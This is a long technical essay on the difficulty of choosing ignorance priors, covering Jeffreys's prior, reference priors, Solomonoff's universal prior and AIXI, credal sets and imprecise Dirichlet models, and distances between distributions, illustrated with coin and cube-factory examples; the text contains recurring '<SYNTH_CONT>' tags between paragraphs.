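The prior is uniform in a different sense, based on how well the experiment can tell coins apart. If we toss a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 5. For a coin with a bias of 0.05, the standard deviation is only about 2.2, so a small difference in bias is easier to detect. Fisher information, I(θ), defines a distance between hypotheses in which a small step dθ has length √I(θ)·dθ, measured roughly in standard deviations of the data. For 100 tosses, the whole range of biases has length 10π, or about 31. The stretch from 0 to 0.1 has length 6.4, and the one from 0.45 to 0.55 has length 2.0. Jeffreys's prior gives each stretch a probability proportional to its length.

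Balasubramanian's *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* interprets Jeffreys's prior as a uniform prior over the distributions that a family of hypotheses indexes. On this view, θ is only a label, and a prior should treat the predictions evenly rather than the values of θ. The companion paper, *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions*, derives the prior from geometry alone, without appealing to coding or data compression.

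The statisticians Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and R. V. Ramamoorthi obtained the same result with a packing construction like Dembski's, but they measured the distance between hypotheses by how much their predictions differ. For well-behaved families, the limit is Jeffreys's prior.

A coin with bias θ can be plotted as the point (√θ, √(1 − θ)), which lies on a quarter of a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two points is the *Hellinger distance* between the coins' predictions, a standard distance between distributions, so coins packed at equal Hellinger distances are evenly spaced along the arc. If we space them 0.001 radians apart, 1,571 coins fit on the arc, and 322 of them (20.5%) have a bias of at most 0.1.

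As with Dembski's construction, equal spacing alone gives an ignorant agent no reason to hold the belief. The number of coins in a range that an experiment could distinguish has no obvious connection to how likely the coin is to be in that range.

### Why the Fisher metric

Invariance under a change of coordinates is also easier to achieve than it looks. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that every Riemannian metric (a rule that gives lengths to small steps) transforms consistently under a smooth change of coordinates. Any such metric on the space of hypotheses defines a volume, and if the total volume is finite, a prior proportional to volume is invariant in the same way as Jeffreys's. For example, an agent that measures the distance between coins as |θ₁ − θ₂| and carries that metric into every other coordinate will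 always get the prior that is flat in θ.

The argument for the Fisher metric in particular is a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, the experimenter also rolls a fair die and writes down the number. The record now has seven possible outcomes instead of two, but the die carries no information about the coin's bias, so it seems reasonable to require that adding it leave the distances between hypotheses unchanged. Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric on distributions over finite sets that meets every requirement of this kind.

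The main steps of the argument are short. Let u be a small change in a distribution, with entries u_a that sum to zero.

1. **Equal probabilities.** At the distribution that makes n outcomes equally probable, swapping outcomes must not affect lengths. The squared length of u must therefore be α_n·Σu_a² for some constant α_n.
2. **Splitting every outcome.** Use a fair lottery to split each outcome into k equal parts. Each u_a becomes k changes of size u_a/k, so the sum of squares falls by a factor of k. To keep the length the same, α must rise by a factor of k, which makes α_n proportional to n.
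3. **Unequal probabilities.** If outcome a has probability p_a = m_a/N, split it into m_a equal parts. All N parts are then equally probable, and the first two steps give a squared length proportional to Σu_a²/p_a. Continuity extends this to probabilities that aren't fractions.

For the coin, u = (dθ, −dθ), and the formula gives dθ²/(θ(1 − θ)), which matches the Fisher information from one toss.

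Other versions of the theorem start from different requirements. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) shows that, under mild continuity conditions, the Fisher metric is also the only one, up to scale, for which randomly processing the data never increases the distance between hypotheses. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) compares several versions and argues that some require more invariance than is natural for exponential families, a class of models that includes the coin and the normal distribution.

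I think the first step is questionable because it treats outcomes as bare labels. If the outcomes are cube sizes, swapping a cube of edge 1.9 cm with one of edge 0.1 cm leaves all Fisher distances unchanged. An agent who thinks that, when the true edge is 2.0 cm, predicting 1.9 is a smaller mistake than predicting 0.1 has a reason to reject that step, and Chentsov's theorem then doesn't apply. Even an agent who accepts the Fisher metric needs a further reason to make its belief proportional to volume.

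### The choice of experiment

Jeffreys's rule requires a likelihood, and van Fraassen's cube factory doesn't supply one because the agent isn't planning an experiment. If we add a measurement, the choice between edge and volume depends on the instrument. If the agent will measure the next cube's edge with a ruler whose random error has the same spread for every cube, the Fisher information is constant over edge length, and the prior probability of an edge below 1 cm is 1/2. If the agent will instead weigh the cube on scales whose error has the same spread for every cube, the information is constant over volume, and the probability is 1/8.

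The prior is different again for an instrument with a fixed percentage error. As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains, Jeffreys's prior for a scale parameter is proportional to 1/scale, which is flat on a logarithmic axis. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the edge is also flat in the logarithm of the volume, because the second logarithm is three times the first. But the integral of 1/x is infinite near zero, so the prior is *improper*, meaning that no rescaling makes it integrate to 1. The agent therefore has no prior probability that the edge is below 1 cm, although it may have one after taking a measurement.

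The rule for ending an experiment can matter as well. Suppose one experimenter plans to toss the coin ten times and gets three heads. Another tosses until the third head, which comes on the tenth toss. Both likelihoods are proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷, so an agent who uses the same prior in both cases would draw the same conclusion.

Jeffreys's rule gives the two plans different priors. For the second plan, the expected number of tosses is r/θ, where r is the required number of heads, and each toss contributes 1/(θ(1 − θ)) to the information. The total is r/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). This prior favours small biases because a coin that rarely lands heads would take many tosses, which would reveal a lot about it. The expected bias after the data is 3.5/11, or about 0.32, for the first experimenter and 3/10.5, or about 0.29, for the second. They saw the same record,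 and their estimates differ only because they had different plans for when to stop.

This dependence on the experiment conflicts with the *likelihood principle*, which holds that data should affect beliefs only through the likelihood. Mattingly and colleagues note that a second, different experiment may require a new prior, and the resulting change in belief doesn't follow Bayes' theorem. The dependence also arises in applied work. In *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026), a study of methods for paired measurements in several groups, Jeffreys's prior depends indirectly on the sample sizes.

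A defender can reply that the prior is a convention for reporting what an experiment would add for someone who knew very little, so it naturally depends on the experiment. But the defender can then no longer claim that the prior represents what the agent believes about the coin, since the coin is the same whichever experiment is planned.

### Several parameters

With more than one parameter, Jeffreys's rule often gives results that statisticians dislike, and many prefer the *reference priors* that José Bernardo introduced in 1979. A reference prior maximises the *mutual information* between the parameter and the data (the amount one expects to learn from the experiment) in the limit of infinitely many repetitions. For a single parameter in a well-behaved model, it agrees with Jeffreys's prior. With several parameters, the statistician has to rank them by interest and build the prior one parameter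 at a time.

The reference prior depends on how the parameters are ranked. Sivaganesan (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, observes that a single model has many reference priors, one or more for each parameter of interest. Consider a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the reference prior is 1/σ when μ is the parameter of interest. When the ratio μ/σ is of interest, the prior is 1/(σ√(2σ² + μ²)), written as a density over μ and σ. (Jeffreys's determinant rule gives 1/σ².) The agent's belief about μ and σ therefore depends on which quantity somebody wants to learn about. Reference priors are also unfeasible for models with many parameters, according to *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026), because they require an ordering of the parameters and a series of difficult integrals.

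Jeffreys's prior is easier to compute, but it can go badly wrong in such models. Mattingly and colleagues use a cone to show why. One parameter, ϑ, runs along the cone from 0 at the tip to 1 at the base. This length is 50 in the Fisher metric, so the experiment can distinguish about 50 values of ϑ. The other n parameters describe the cone's cross-section, which is at most one standard deviation wide, so the data barely constrain them. The volume of the cross-section nevertheless grows as ϑⁿ, which makes Jeffreys's prior for ϑ equal to (n + 1)ϑⁿ. With n = 25, this prior puts about 94% of its probability in the last tenth of the cone's length.

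Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, measured the effect in a model of radioactive decay. The simulated signal is an average of d exponential decays with unknown rates, observed at 26 times with noise of 0.1. With three decay rates, Jeffreys's prior gives a reasonable fit. With 26 rates and the same data and noise, it pulls the fitted curve more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit. An agent with this prior would then learn less than one bit from the experiment on average. Abbott and Machta also calculated a worst-case bias of more than 500 bits, which is how much worse the prior predicts the data for the least favoured parameter values than it does on average.

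They found a similar concentration in models of enzyme reactions, with worst-case biases of about 14 bits for three rate constants and 28 bits for eight. More data would eventually solve the problem, because repeating an experiment M times multiplies every Fisher length by √M. But scientific models often have parameter directions whose Fisher lengths are 10⁻¹⁰ times the longest, so making those directions measurable would take about 10²⁰ repetitions.

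Mattingly and colleagues recommend applying Bernardo's criterion to the amount of data one will collect. The resulting prior is still independent of coordinates, and in the decay model, parameters beyond the third hardly affect it. But it usually puts all its weight on isolated points, and it changes with the number of repetitions. For a single coin toss, it gives probability 1/2 to a bias of 0 and 1/2 to a bias of 1. An agent who held this belief and saw one head would be certain that the coin always lands heads. Mattingly and colleagues accept that the prior will usually exclude the true parameter value, because they want a simple model suited to the data. That is a sensible aim for a scientist choosing a model, but it makes the prior even less suitable as a starting belief.

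Abbott and Machta also tested a log-normal prior, a bell curve over the logarithms of the decay rates. They call it not strongly principled, and it depends on the choice of coordinates. It still did better than Jeffreys's prior when there were many parameters, so the bias came from the invariant measure itself.

Cosmologists have reported both benefits and problems from the Jeffreys prior. *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026), an analysis of a galaxy survey, uses it to remove shifts caused by averaging over poorly constrained parameters, but warns that in high dimensions it can bring back biases despite its invariance. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* expects the data to outweigh the prior, in which case the choice of prior hardly matters.

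### Weighting hypotheses by program length

Jeffreys's rule needs a family of hypotheses with smooth parameters, but Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal is meant to cover every hypothesis that a computer could express. Its outcomes are endless sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode other kinds of data. A *universal machine* U is a computer that can imitate every other computer when given suitable instructions. The *universal prior* P_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x when its program is a string of fair coin tosses. Each ℓ-bit program for x contributes 2^(−ℓ) to this probability, so strings with short programs are more probable. The length of the shortest program for x is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K_U(x).

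There are infinitely many universal machines, and they assign different probabilities. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. Since U can imitate any other machine V, there is some instruction p, say c bits long, that makes U behave like V on whatever follows. Putting p in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. So for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c  and  P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·P_V(x)

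The same holds with U and V swapped, perhaps with a different constant. The constants depend on the two machines but not on x, so they make little difference to the complexity per bit of very long strings.

For any particular string, however, the constant can be as large as we like. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. The machine probably has no short program for s, so s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its program is 0, and runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the program when the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2. The invariance theorem holds for these two machines with a constant of about a million bits.

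Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction* against reading too much into the theorem. The complexities per bit under any two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make its two complexities differ by any amount. Sterkenburg also explains that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture of all the hypotheses, so choosing the machine is another way to specify a prior.

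An agent that uses the universal prior to predict a sequence generated by a program will still predict well eventually, whichever machine defines the prior. The number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it on that machine. Changing the machine changes this bound by at most a constant. But if the shortest program is over a million bits long, the bound doesn't rule out a million mistakes before the agent predicts well.

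Small errors in the predictor can do more harm. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that approximate the universal one to within η bits of KL divergence (the expected log-ratio of the two predictors' probabilities). If the true source of the data has prior weight w, the approximation can add an error of order η/w, and they prove that no better bound is possible in general. The added error is only of order η when averaged over sources according to the prior. The approximation is therefore harmless for sources that are simple relative to the chosen machine, but may be very harmful for complex ones.

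Li and Teng also bound the average error when the sources follow a different prior, whose weights are at most C times the original ones. The bound is of order log C + Cη, where η is the approximation error. Switching to another universal machine changes the prior in this way, with C roughly 2^c for a c-bit instruction. A 20-bit instruction makes C about a million, so an approximation error of 0.001 bits, negligible under the first machine, adds about a thousand to the bound under the second.

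### AIXI and the choice of machine

The choice of machine matters more when the agent also acts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI.

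Their main construction, a "dogmatic" prior, starts from any computable policy π, however bad, and an ordinary universal prior ξ over environments, with rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, ν pays a reward of 0 forever.
2. Mix the two into a new prior, with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small positive number. This is also a universal prior, because it still gives some weight to every computable environment.
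3. While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations. No evidence can shift the balance between them, and the agent keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε) on ν.
4. Deviating from π can then earn at most ε/(1 + ε) in expectation. If π itself promises more than ε, the agent sticks to it.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% certain that any deviation from π leads to permanent ruin, and it never tests this belief. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will also get a third of them right, fewer than if it guessed at random. If it cares only about the next reward, the prospect of later ruin doesn't affect its choices, and it predicts well. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages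 an agent's rewards over all computable environments using a universal prior. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they also construct a universal prior under which all policies are equally good.

Two machines can be close by the standard of the invariance theorem and still produce agents that behave completely differently. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can imitate the original with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Imitation in the other direction takes roughly enough bits to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, which need not be many for a simple policy.

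Prediction and action differ because a predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI does learn to predict the consequences of its own policy. Forcing it to explore would help it escape a dogmatic prior, but Leike and Hutter point out that exploring enough to do so may lead it into traps that it knows are probably dangerous.

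*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more positive about AIXI. It calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" and describes AIXI as optimal because no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under that prior. The optimality claim is correct when the agent is judged by the same prior it uses. But Leike and Hutter argue that this standard is very weak, since every computable policy, even doing nothing, is nearly optimal under some universal prior.

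### Looking for a natural machine

These results would matter less if there were a principled way to exclude strange machines. Müller tried to find one based on how easily machines can imitate each other. The machine with the million-bit string built in can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Müller considered a random walk that starts at some universal machine, feeds it random bits, and moves to whatever machine it then imitates. If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, strange machines would have low ones, and the frequencies would give a prior over machines that didn't depend on the starting point.

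Müller proved that a random walk among all universal machines doesn't settle into fixed frequencies. There is a chain of machines in which the walk moves from the i-th to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i), so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least a 0.288 chance of following the chain forever. Fixed frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but they depend on which set we choose.

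Müller gives a more general reason for the failure. Applying any computable renaming of strings, such as swapping every 0 with a 1, to the output of every machine leaves the set of universal machines unchanged, along with the pattern of which machines imitate which. A prior based only on that pattern would have to give a string the same probability as each of its renamed versions. There are infinitely many of these, so every string would get probability zero. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because the same objects can always be encoded as strings in different ways.

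This argument resembles the one that no distribution on an interval stays the same under every way of cutting and stretching the interval, and it has a similar limit. It rules out a prior that treats all encodings alike, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has a reason to prefer some encodings. That reason has to come from outside the theory of computation.

Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) considers a prior that gives some weight to every universal machine and averages their predictions. For any computable choice of weights, the result is exactly the universal prior of some single machine, and every universal prior arises in this way. The agent still has to pick the weights. But averaging lets the agent learn from a collection of sequences by shifting weight towards the machines that predicted the earlier ones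 well. Young proves that the agent's average excess error then tends to zero as the collection grows.

Another response is to choose the machine by agreement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt one "Schelling point" machine, one that people can coordinate on because it stands out. People could still write programs in any language with a short interpreter on it, and the constants in the theorems would stay small. This would make researchers' results comparable. But a convention gives no reason to think that hypotheses with short programs on the agreed machine are more likely to be true.

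The remaining option is to rely only on results that hold for every universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside other agents, acknowledges that its use of the universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding, so it proves its main theorem for all of them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) similarly counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it is the same for every universal machine. By Müller's construction, the probability of any particular finite string depends on the machine, so this standard leaves mainly claims about what happens in the long run.

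## Replacing one prior with a set of priors

An agent that cannot justify a particular coordinate, experiment or universal machine can decline to choose one. It can hold a credal set that contains the priors the different choices would give it, and update each member by Bayes' rule. (The infradistributions of infra-Bayesianism generalise this idea.)

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, motivates the proposal with an example about Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. If an agent thinks 20,000 word counts are possible and has no idea which is right, a uniform prior assigns probability 1/20,000 to the claim that the play has exactly 16,633 words. The agent would also assign a tiny probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film. The agent should be astonished if the second claim turned out to be true, but not if the first did, yet a single prior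 represents both attitudes by a small number.

### Every power of the edge

In the cube factory, suppose the set contains every prior that is flat in x^k, where x is the edge length and k is any positive number. These priors give "the edge is at most 1 cm" a probability of (1/2)^k, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so the set gives no information about how likely that event is. An agent that describes cubes by volume gets the same set, because a prior that is flat in the k-th power of the volume is flat in the 3k-th power of the edge length.

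The set does constrain the probabilities of other events. The probability of an edge between 0.5 and 1 cm is (1/2)^k − (1/4)^k, which is never above 1/4. If the agent had instead described each cube by how far its edge falls short of 2 cm, and admitted every prior that is flat in a power of that shortfall, the set would still not constrain the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm, but the limit for an edge between 0.5 and 1 cm would be about 0.31. The limits therefore still depend on the choice of coordinates, because that choice affects which family of priors the agent admits.

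### Walley's principle and the imprecise Dirichlet model

An event's *lower probability* and *upper probability* are the smallest and largest values that the members of a credal set give it, or the limits those values approach. The statistician Peter Walley's *representation invariance principle* requires that neither depend on how finely the agent divides up the outcomes. *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* (de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur, 2007) gives the example of an agent drawing balls from an urn. The agent's prediction about "red or green" should be the same whether it lists red and green separately or as one category.

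De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur combine this principle with the demand that an ignorant agent treat all categories alike. Before any data, every event that is neither certain nor impossible must then have the same lower probability, L. If there are three categories a, b and c, every prior in the set gives "a or b" at least the lower probability of a plus that of b. So L is at least 2L, and L must be 0. Each such event's negation also has lower probability 0, so the event has upper probability 1. No single prior can meet these demands, and a set that meets them must start out *vacuous*, with bounds of 0 and 1 for every such event.

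A vacuous start does not determine what happens next. De Cooman and colleagues say that learning takes a "leap of faith", some assumption beyond invariance. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* (1996) makes one about the unknown long-run proportions θ₁, …, θ_K of K categories. A *Dirichlet prior* over these has a density proportional to

θ₁^(s·t₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(s·t_K − 1)

The numbers t_j are positive and sum to 1, and t_j is the prior's expected value for θ_j. The positive number s controls how strongly the prior resists data. Walley's model fixes s and admits every choice of the t_j. After n_j observations of category j in N trials, each prior gives the category a probability of (n_j + s·t_j)/(N + s) on the next trial. As t_j ranges from 0 to 1, this gives the bounds

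n_j/(N + s)  and  (n_j + s)/(N + s)

If 3 of the first 10 cubes have edges of at most 1 cm and s = 2, the probability that the next cube is also this small is between 3/12 = 0.25 and 5/12 ≈ 0.417. Unlike Jeffreys's rule, the model gives the same bounds whether the inspector planned to stop after ten cubes or after the third small one.

Refining the categories doesn't change the imprecise Dirichlet model's bounds either. With two categories, a uniform prior over the proportions gives the next cube a probability of 4/12, or 0.333, of being small. If the agent splits the large cubes into three sizes, this falls to 4/14, or 0.286. If it splits the small cubes into three sizes, it rises to 6/14, or 0.429. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.417 in all three cases. Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that merging categories adds up their values of t and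 leaves s unchanged. The total t for small cubes can therefore still be anything between 0 and 1, however many categories it is spread over.

The model achieves this by leaving out how near outcomes are to one another. Suppose an inspector sorts cubes into bands 0.1 cm wide and finds that the first hundred all have edges between 1.0 and 1.1 cm. With s = 2, the probability that the next cube falls in the band from 1.1 to 1.2 cm has bounds of 0 and 0.02, and the bounds are the same for the band from 0.1 to 0.2 cm. An agent needs a metric to judge the first of these bands more likely because it is closer to the observed edges.

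The value of s is also open. The gap between the bounds is s/(N + s), so s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial gap of 1. If s is close to 0, one small cube makes the agent almost certain that the next will be small, and if s is huge, the agent hardly learns. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, partly because with s = 1 the bounds already include the answers that the standard Bayesian and frequentist methods give in some simple tests. Walley's principle doesn't single out this model either, since *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) constructs a different model that also satisfies the principle.

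### Norton's case against probabilities

*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) draws a more radical conclusion from the paradoxes, that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and the agent has no idea which. Indifference gives all three the same degree of belief, I. If the agent merges Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", indifference gives the British Isles the same degree as France. France is the same proposition in both descriptions, so its degree is still I, and the British Isles must also have degree I. Ireland, Great Britain and the two combined then all have the same degree, which is impossible for probabilities unless I is zero.

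Norton's second argument uses only perfectly symmetric relabellings, to avoid the objection that a list of three countries differs from a list of two, so the agent might have a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose the agent knows only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. It could describe the quantity by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Both relabellings keep the range from 0 to 1, reverse its order, and undo themselves when applied twice, so Norton argues that neither should change an ignorant agent's beliefs.

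If the first transformation leaves a prior unchanged, the interval from 0 to 0.5 must be as probable as the interval from 0.5 to 1. If the second transformation also leaves the prior unchanged, the interval from 0 to 0.5 must be as probable as the interval from 0.134 to 1. The interval from 0.134 to 0.5 then has probability zero. Repeating the argument from other starting points gives probability zero to intervals around every value of x, which is impossible for a probability distribution. Norton instead assigns the single value I to every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible.

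Benétreau-Dupin replies that the set of all probability distributions captures most of this. It gives every such proposition the bounds 0 and 1, however the agent describes the possibilities. Norton objects that ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, whereas an agent represented by this set seems to hold all of them at once. But on the usual interpretation, which Benétreau-Dupin takes from the philosopher James Joyce, the agent believes only what holds under every distribution in the set.

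Norton also requires that a state of ignorance stay the same when every proposition is swapped with its negation. The set fails this test because a prior that gives each country 1/3 would become a function that gives each 2/3, and these add up to 2 instead of 1. Benétreau-Dupin concedes the failure and rejects the test. Rejecting it seems reasonable, because the bounds already treat each proposition and its negation alike. Norton's alternative also has a serious drawback, since Norton describes the ignorance state as resistant to Bayesian updating and it is unclear how an agent could ever leave it.

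Norton's teaching chapter describes a milder option, developed by the philosopher Ben Eva. The agent ranks a whole as more probable than each of its parts but refuses to compare mutually exclusive outcomes. The set of all priors that give each country a nonzero probability produces the same ranking. Under every prior in the set, "the British Isles" is more probable than "Ireland", but France is more probable than Ireland under some priors and less probable under others.

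### Sets that never learn

The set of all distributions has the same trouble with learning as Norton's ignorance state. Suppose the agent admits Dirichlet priors with every value of s. After 3 small cubes in 10, the prior with s = 10,000 and t = 0.99 still gives a probability of 0.989 that the next cube is small. A million more cubes would outweigh that prior, but the set also contains priors with much larger values of s. The bounds therefore stay at 0 and 1 however many cubes the agent sees, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. The set of priors that are flat in powers of the edge can also have this problem. If the agent learns that a cube's edge is at most 1.5 cm, the probability that it is at most 1 cm becomes (2/3)^k, which still covers everything between 0 and 1.

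One remedy is to exclude the stubborn priors, as Walley's model does by fixing s. But many defenders of credal sets are evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, and an ignorant agent has no evidence against the stubborn priors. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this dilemma and attributes the charge of inertia to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets, and that a credal set can solve van Fraassen's factory puzzle. In Walley's model, an agent can start with vacuous predictions and still learn, at least when it observes the outcomes perfectly.

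*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007) proves that even this depends on perfect observation. Suppose the inspector misreads one cube in a million. The hypothesis that every cube is small then gives any record a positive probability, because all the apparently large cubes could be misreadings. For any finite record, Walley's set contains priors so concentrated near that hypothesis that the record barely moves them. The upper probability that the next cube is small therefore remains 1, and the same argument applied to large cubes keeps the lower probability at 0. With no misreadings, the bounds after 3 small cubes in 10 were 0.25 and 0.417. The model's conclusions are therefore not robust to an arbitrarily small change in the assumed error rate.

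Piatti and colleagues recommend looking for sets of priors that express slightly more than near-ignorance. For example, an agent could require every t_j to be at least 0.01. It would then learn from imperfect observations, but its bounds would again depend on the categories, since splitting one category into ten would raise that category's minimum from 0.01 to 0.1. Any agent with imperfect observations of this kind has to give up either full representation invariance or learning, because treating all ways of dividing the outcomes alike requires vacuous first predictions, and these stay vacuous under such observations.

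### Updates that widen a belief

New evidence can also make a belief less precise, an effect called *dilation*. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, credits Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman with important work on it. Suppose the agent's probability that a cube is small can be any p between 0 and 1. Someone tosses a fair coin independently of the cube, and the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. An observer who can see both then announces that the coin landed heads if and only if the cube is small.

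Each prior gave this announcement a probability of p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. The joint probability of heads and this announcement is p/2, so the updated probability of heads is p. The agent's belief about a fair coin has widened from exactly 1/2 to everything between 0 and 1. The opposite announcement would have made the probability of heads 1 − p, which covers the same range, so the agent knows in advance that either announcement will widen its belief in this way.

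A defender can say that the agent has learned that the coin's outcome and the cube's size are linked. Every member of the set now gives heads the same probability as a small cube. The bounds for heads alone don't show this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such summaries leave out information that matters for dilation.

This explains the widening, but the widening can still leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent can win $1.10 on heads or lose $1 on tails, and judges each option by the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives it. Before the announcement, the bet is worth 5 cents. After either announcement, its worst-case value is close to −$1, so the agent declines. By its own initial standard, the agent would therefore do better by refusing to hear the announcement or by committing to the bet beforehand.

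### Where to draw the boundary

The case for credal sets rests largely on the arbitrariness of any single prior, but the boundary of a set can be arbitrary too. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay that defends indeterminate beliefs, uses the example of whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Someone who has weighed both sides may feel that any single probability would be arbitrary, although the essay leaves open whether beliefs about this question should be indeterminate. The author accepts that choosing two numbers instead of one is still somewhat arbitrary, but holds that it is less so, and that the exact endpoints stand in for a belief that is really vague.

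The essay's strongest argument that such beliefs differ from an even-odds guess is that they respond differently to weak evidence. Suppose a new consideration multiplies the odds that a pause would help by 1.1. An agent with a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.52 and now thinks a pause is more likely to help than not. An agent whose belief ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 shifts to about 0.32 to 0.72 and still has no view about which is more likely. That seems natural for someone who found the question baffling to begin with.

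Critics reply that the agent has to act anyway, so its choice will reveal a best guess. The essay answers that the agent can choose on other grounds. It favors a rule under which one action is better than another only if it has higher expected utility for every distribution in the set. When this rule leaves several options open, the agent can decide between them on, say, moral grounds, without pretending to know which has the best consequences.

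This answers the objection that sets of priors make no difference, but it makes the boundary of the set more important. Under a rule that requires unanimity, the most extreme priors can block a decision, and these are often the ones the agent has least reason to include. Suppose a buyer will accept a delivery only if every prior gives the next cube a probability of at least 0.26 of being small. After 3 small cubes in 10, the lower bound is 0.273 with s = 1 and 0.25 with s = 2, so the decision depends on the choice of s, which the evidence did not determine. With perfect observations, more data would shrink the problem. After 300 small cubes in 1,000, the bounds for the two values of s differ by less than 0.001.

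An agent with little data needs some other basis for deciding which priors to include in its set. It could start from a prior it finds reasonable and include every distribution within a fixed distance of it, but it would then have to specify how to measure distance between distributions.

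## Measuring the distance between two beliefs

An agent that wants to include every prior close to a reasonable one can measure closeness with many different distances. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten and shows that beliefs can converge under one while staying far apart under another. The distances differ mainly in how much structure they require on the outcome space. Some need only its events, while others need a *ground metric*, a distance between outcomes.

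### Distances that need no ground metric

The *total variation distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) ranges from 0 to 1, though some authors double it. If a bet pays between 0 and 1, its expected payoffs under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q).

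The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the expected log-ratio of the two densities, with the expectation taken under P:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p·log(p/q) dμ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event to which Q gives probability zero. It isn't a metric, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) can differ and because KL(P‖R) can be larger than KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R), which violates the triangle inequality.

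In the cube factory, let P be flat over edge length and Q flat over volume. Their densities over edge length x are 1/2 and 3x²/8. P's density is larger for edges below about 1.155 cm, so the two beliefs disagree most about whether the edge is below that value. P gives this event a probability of 0.577 and Q gives it 0.192, so the total variation distance is 0.385. With natural logarithms, KL(P‖Q) is 0.90 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.43.

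Describing the cubes by volume leaves all three numbers unchanged. The change-of-variables rule multiplies both densities by the same factor |dx/dv|, which cancels in the ratio p/q. More generally, total variation and KL divergence stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling that preserves the events, even one that scatters neighbouring cubes across the whole range.

This invariance means that neither distance depends on how close the outcomes are to each other. Certainty that the edge is 1.9 cm is at total variation distance 1 from certainty that it is 2.0 cm, and so is certainty that it is 0.1 cm. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases. Rounding has the same effect. Suppose one agent's belief is flat over edge length, and another agent gives equal probability to 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 2.00 cm. The second agent is certain that the edge is a whole number of hundredths of a centimetre,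 while the first gives that probability 0. The total variation distance between their beliefs is therefore 1, although few buyers would care about the difference.

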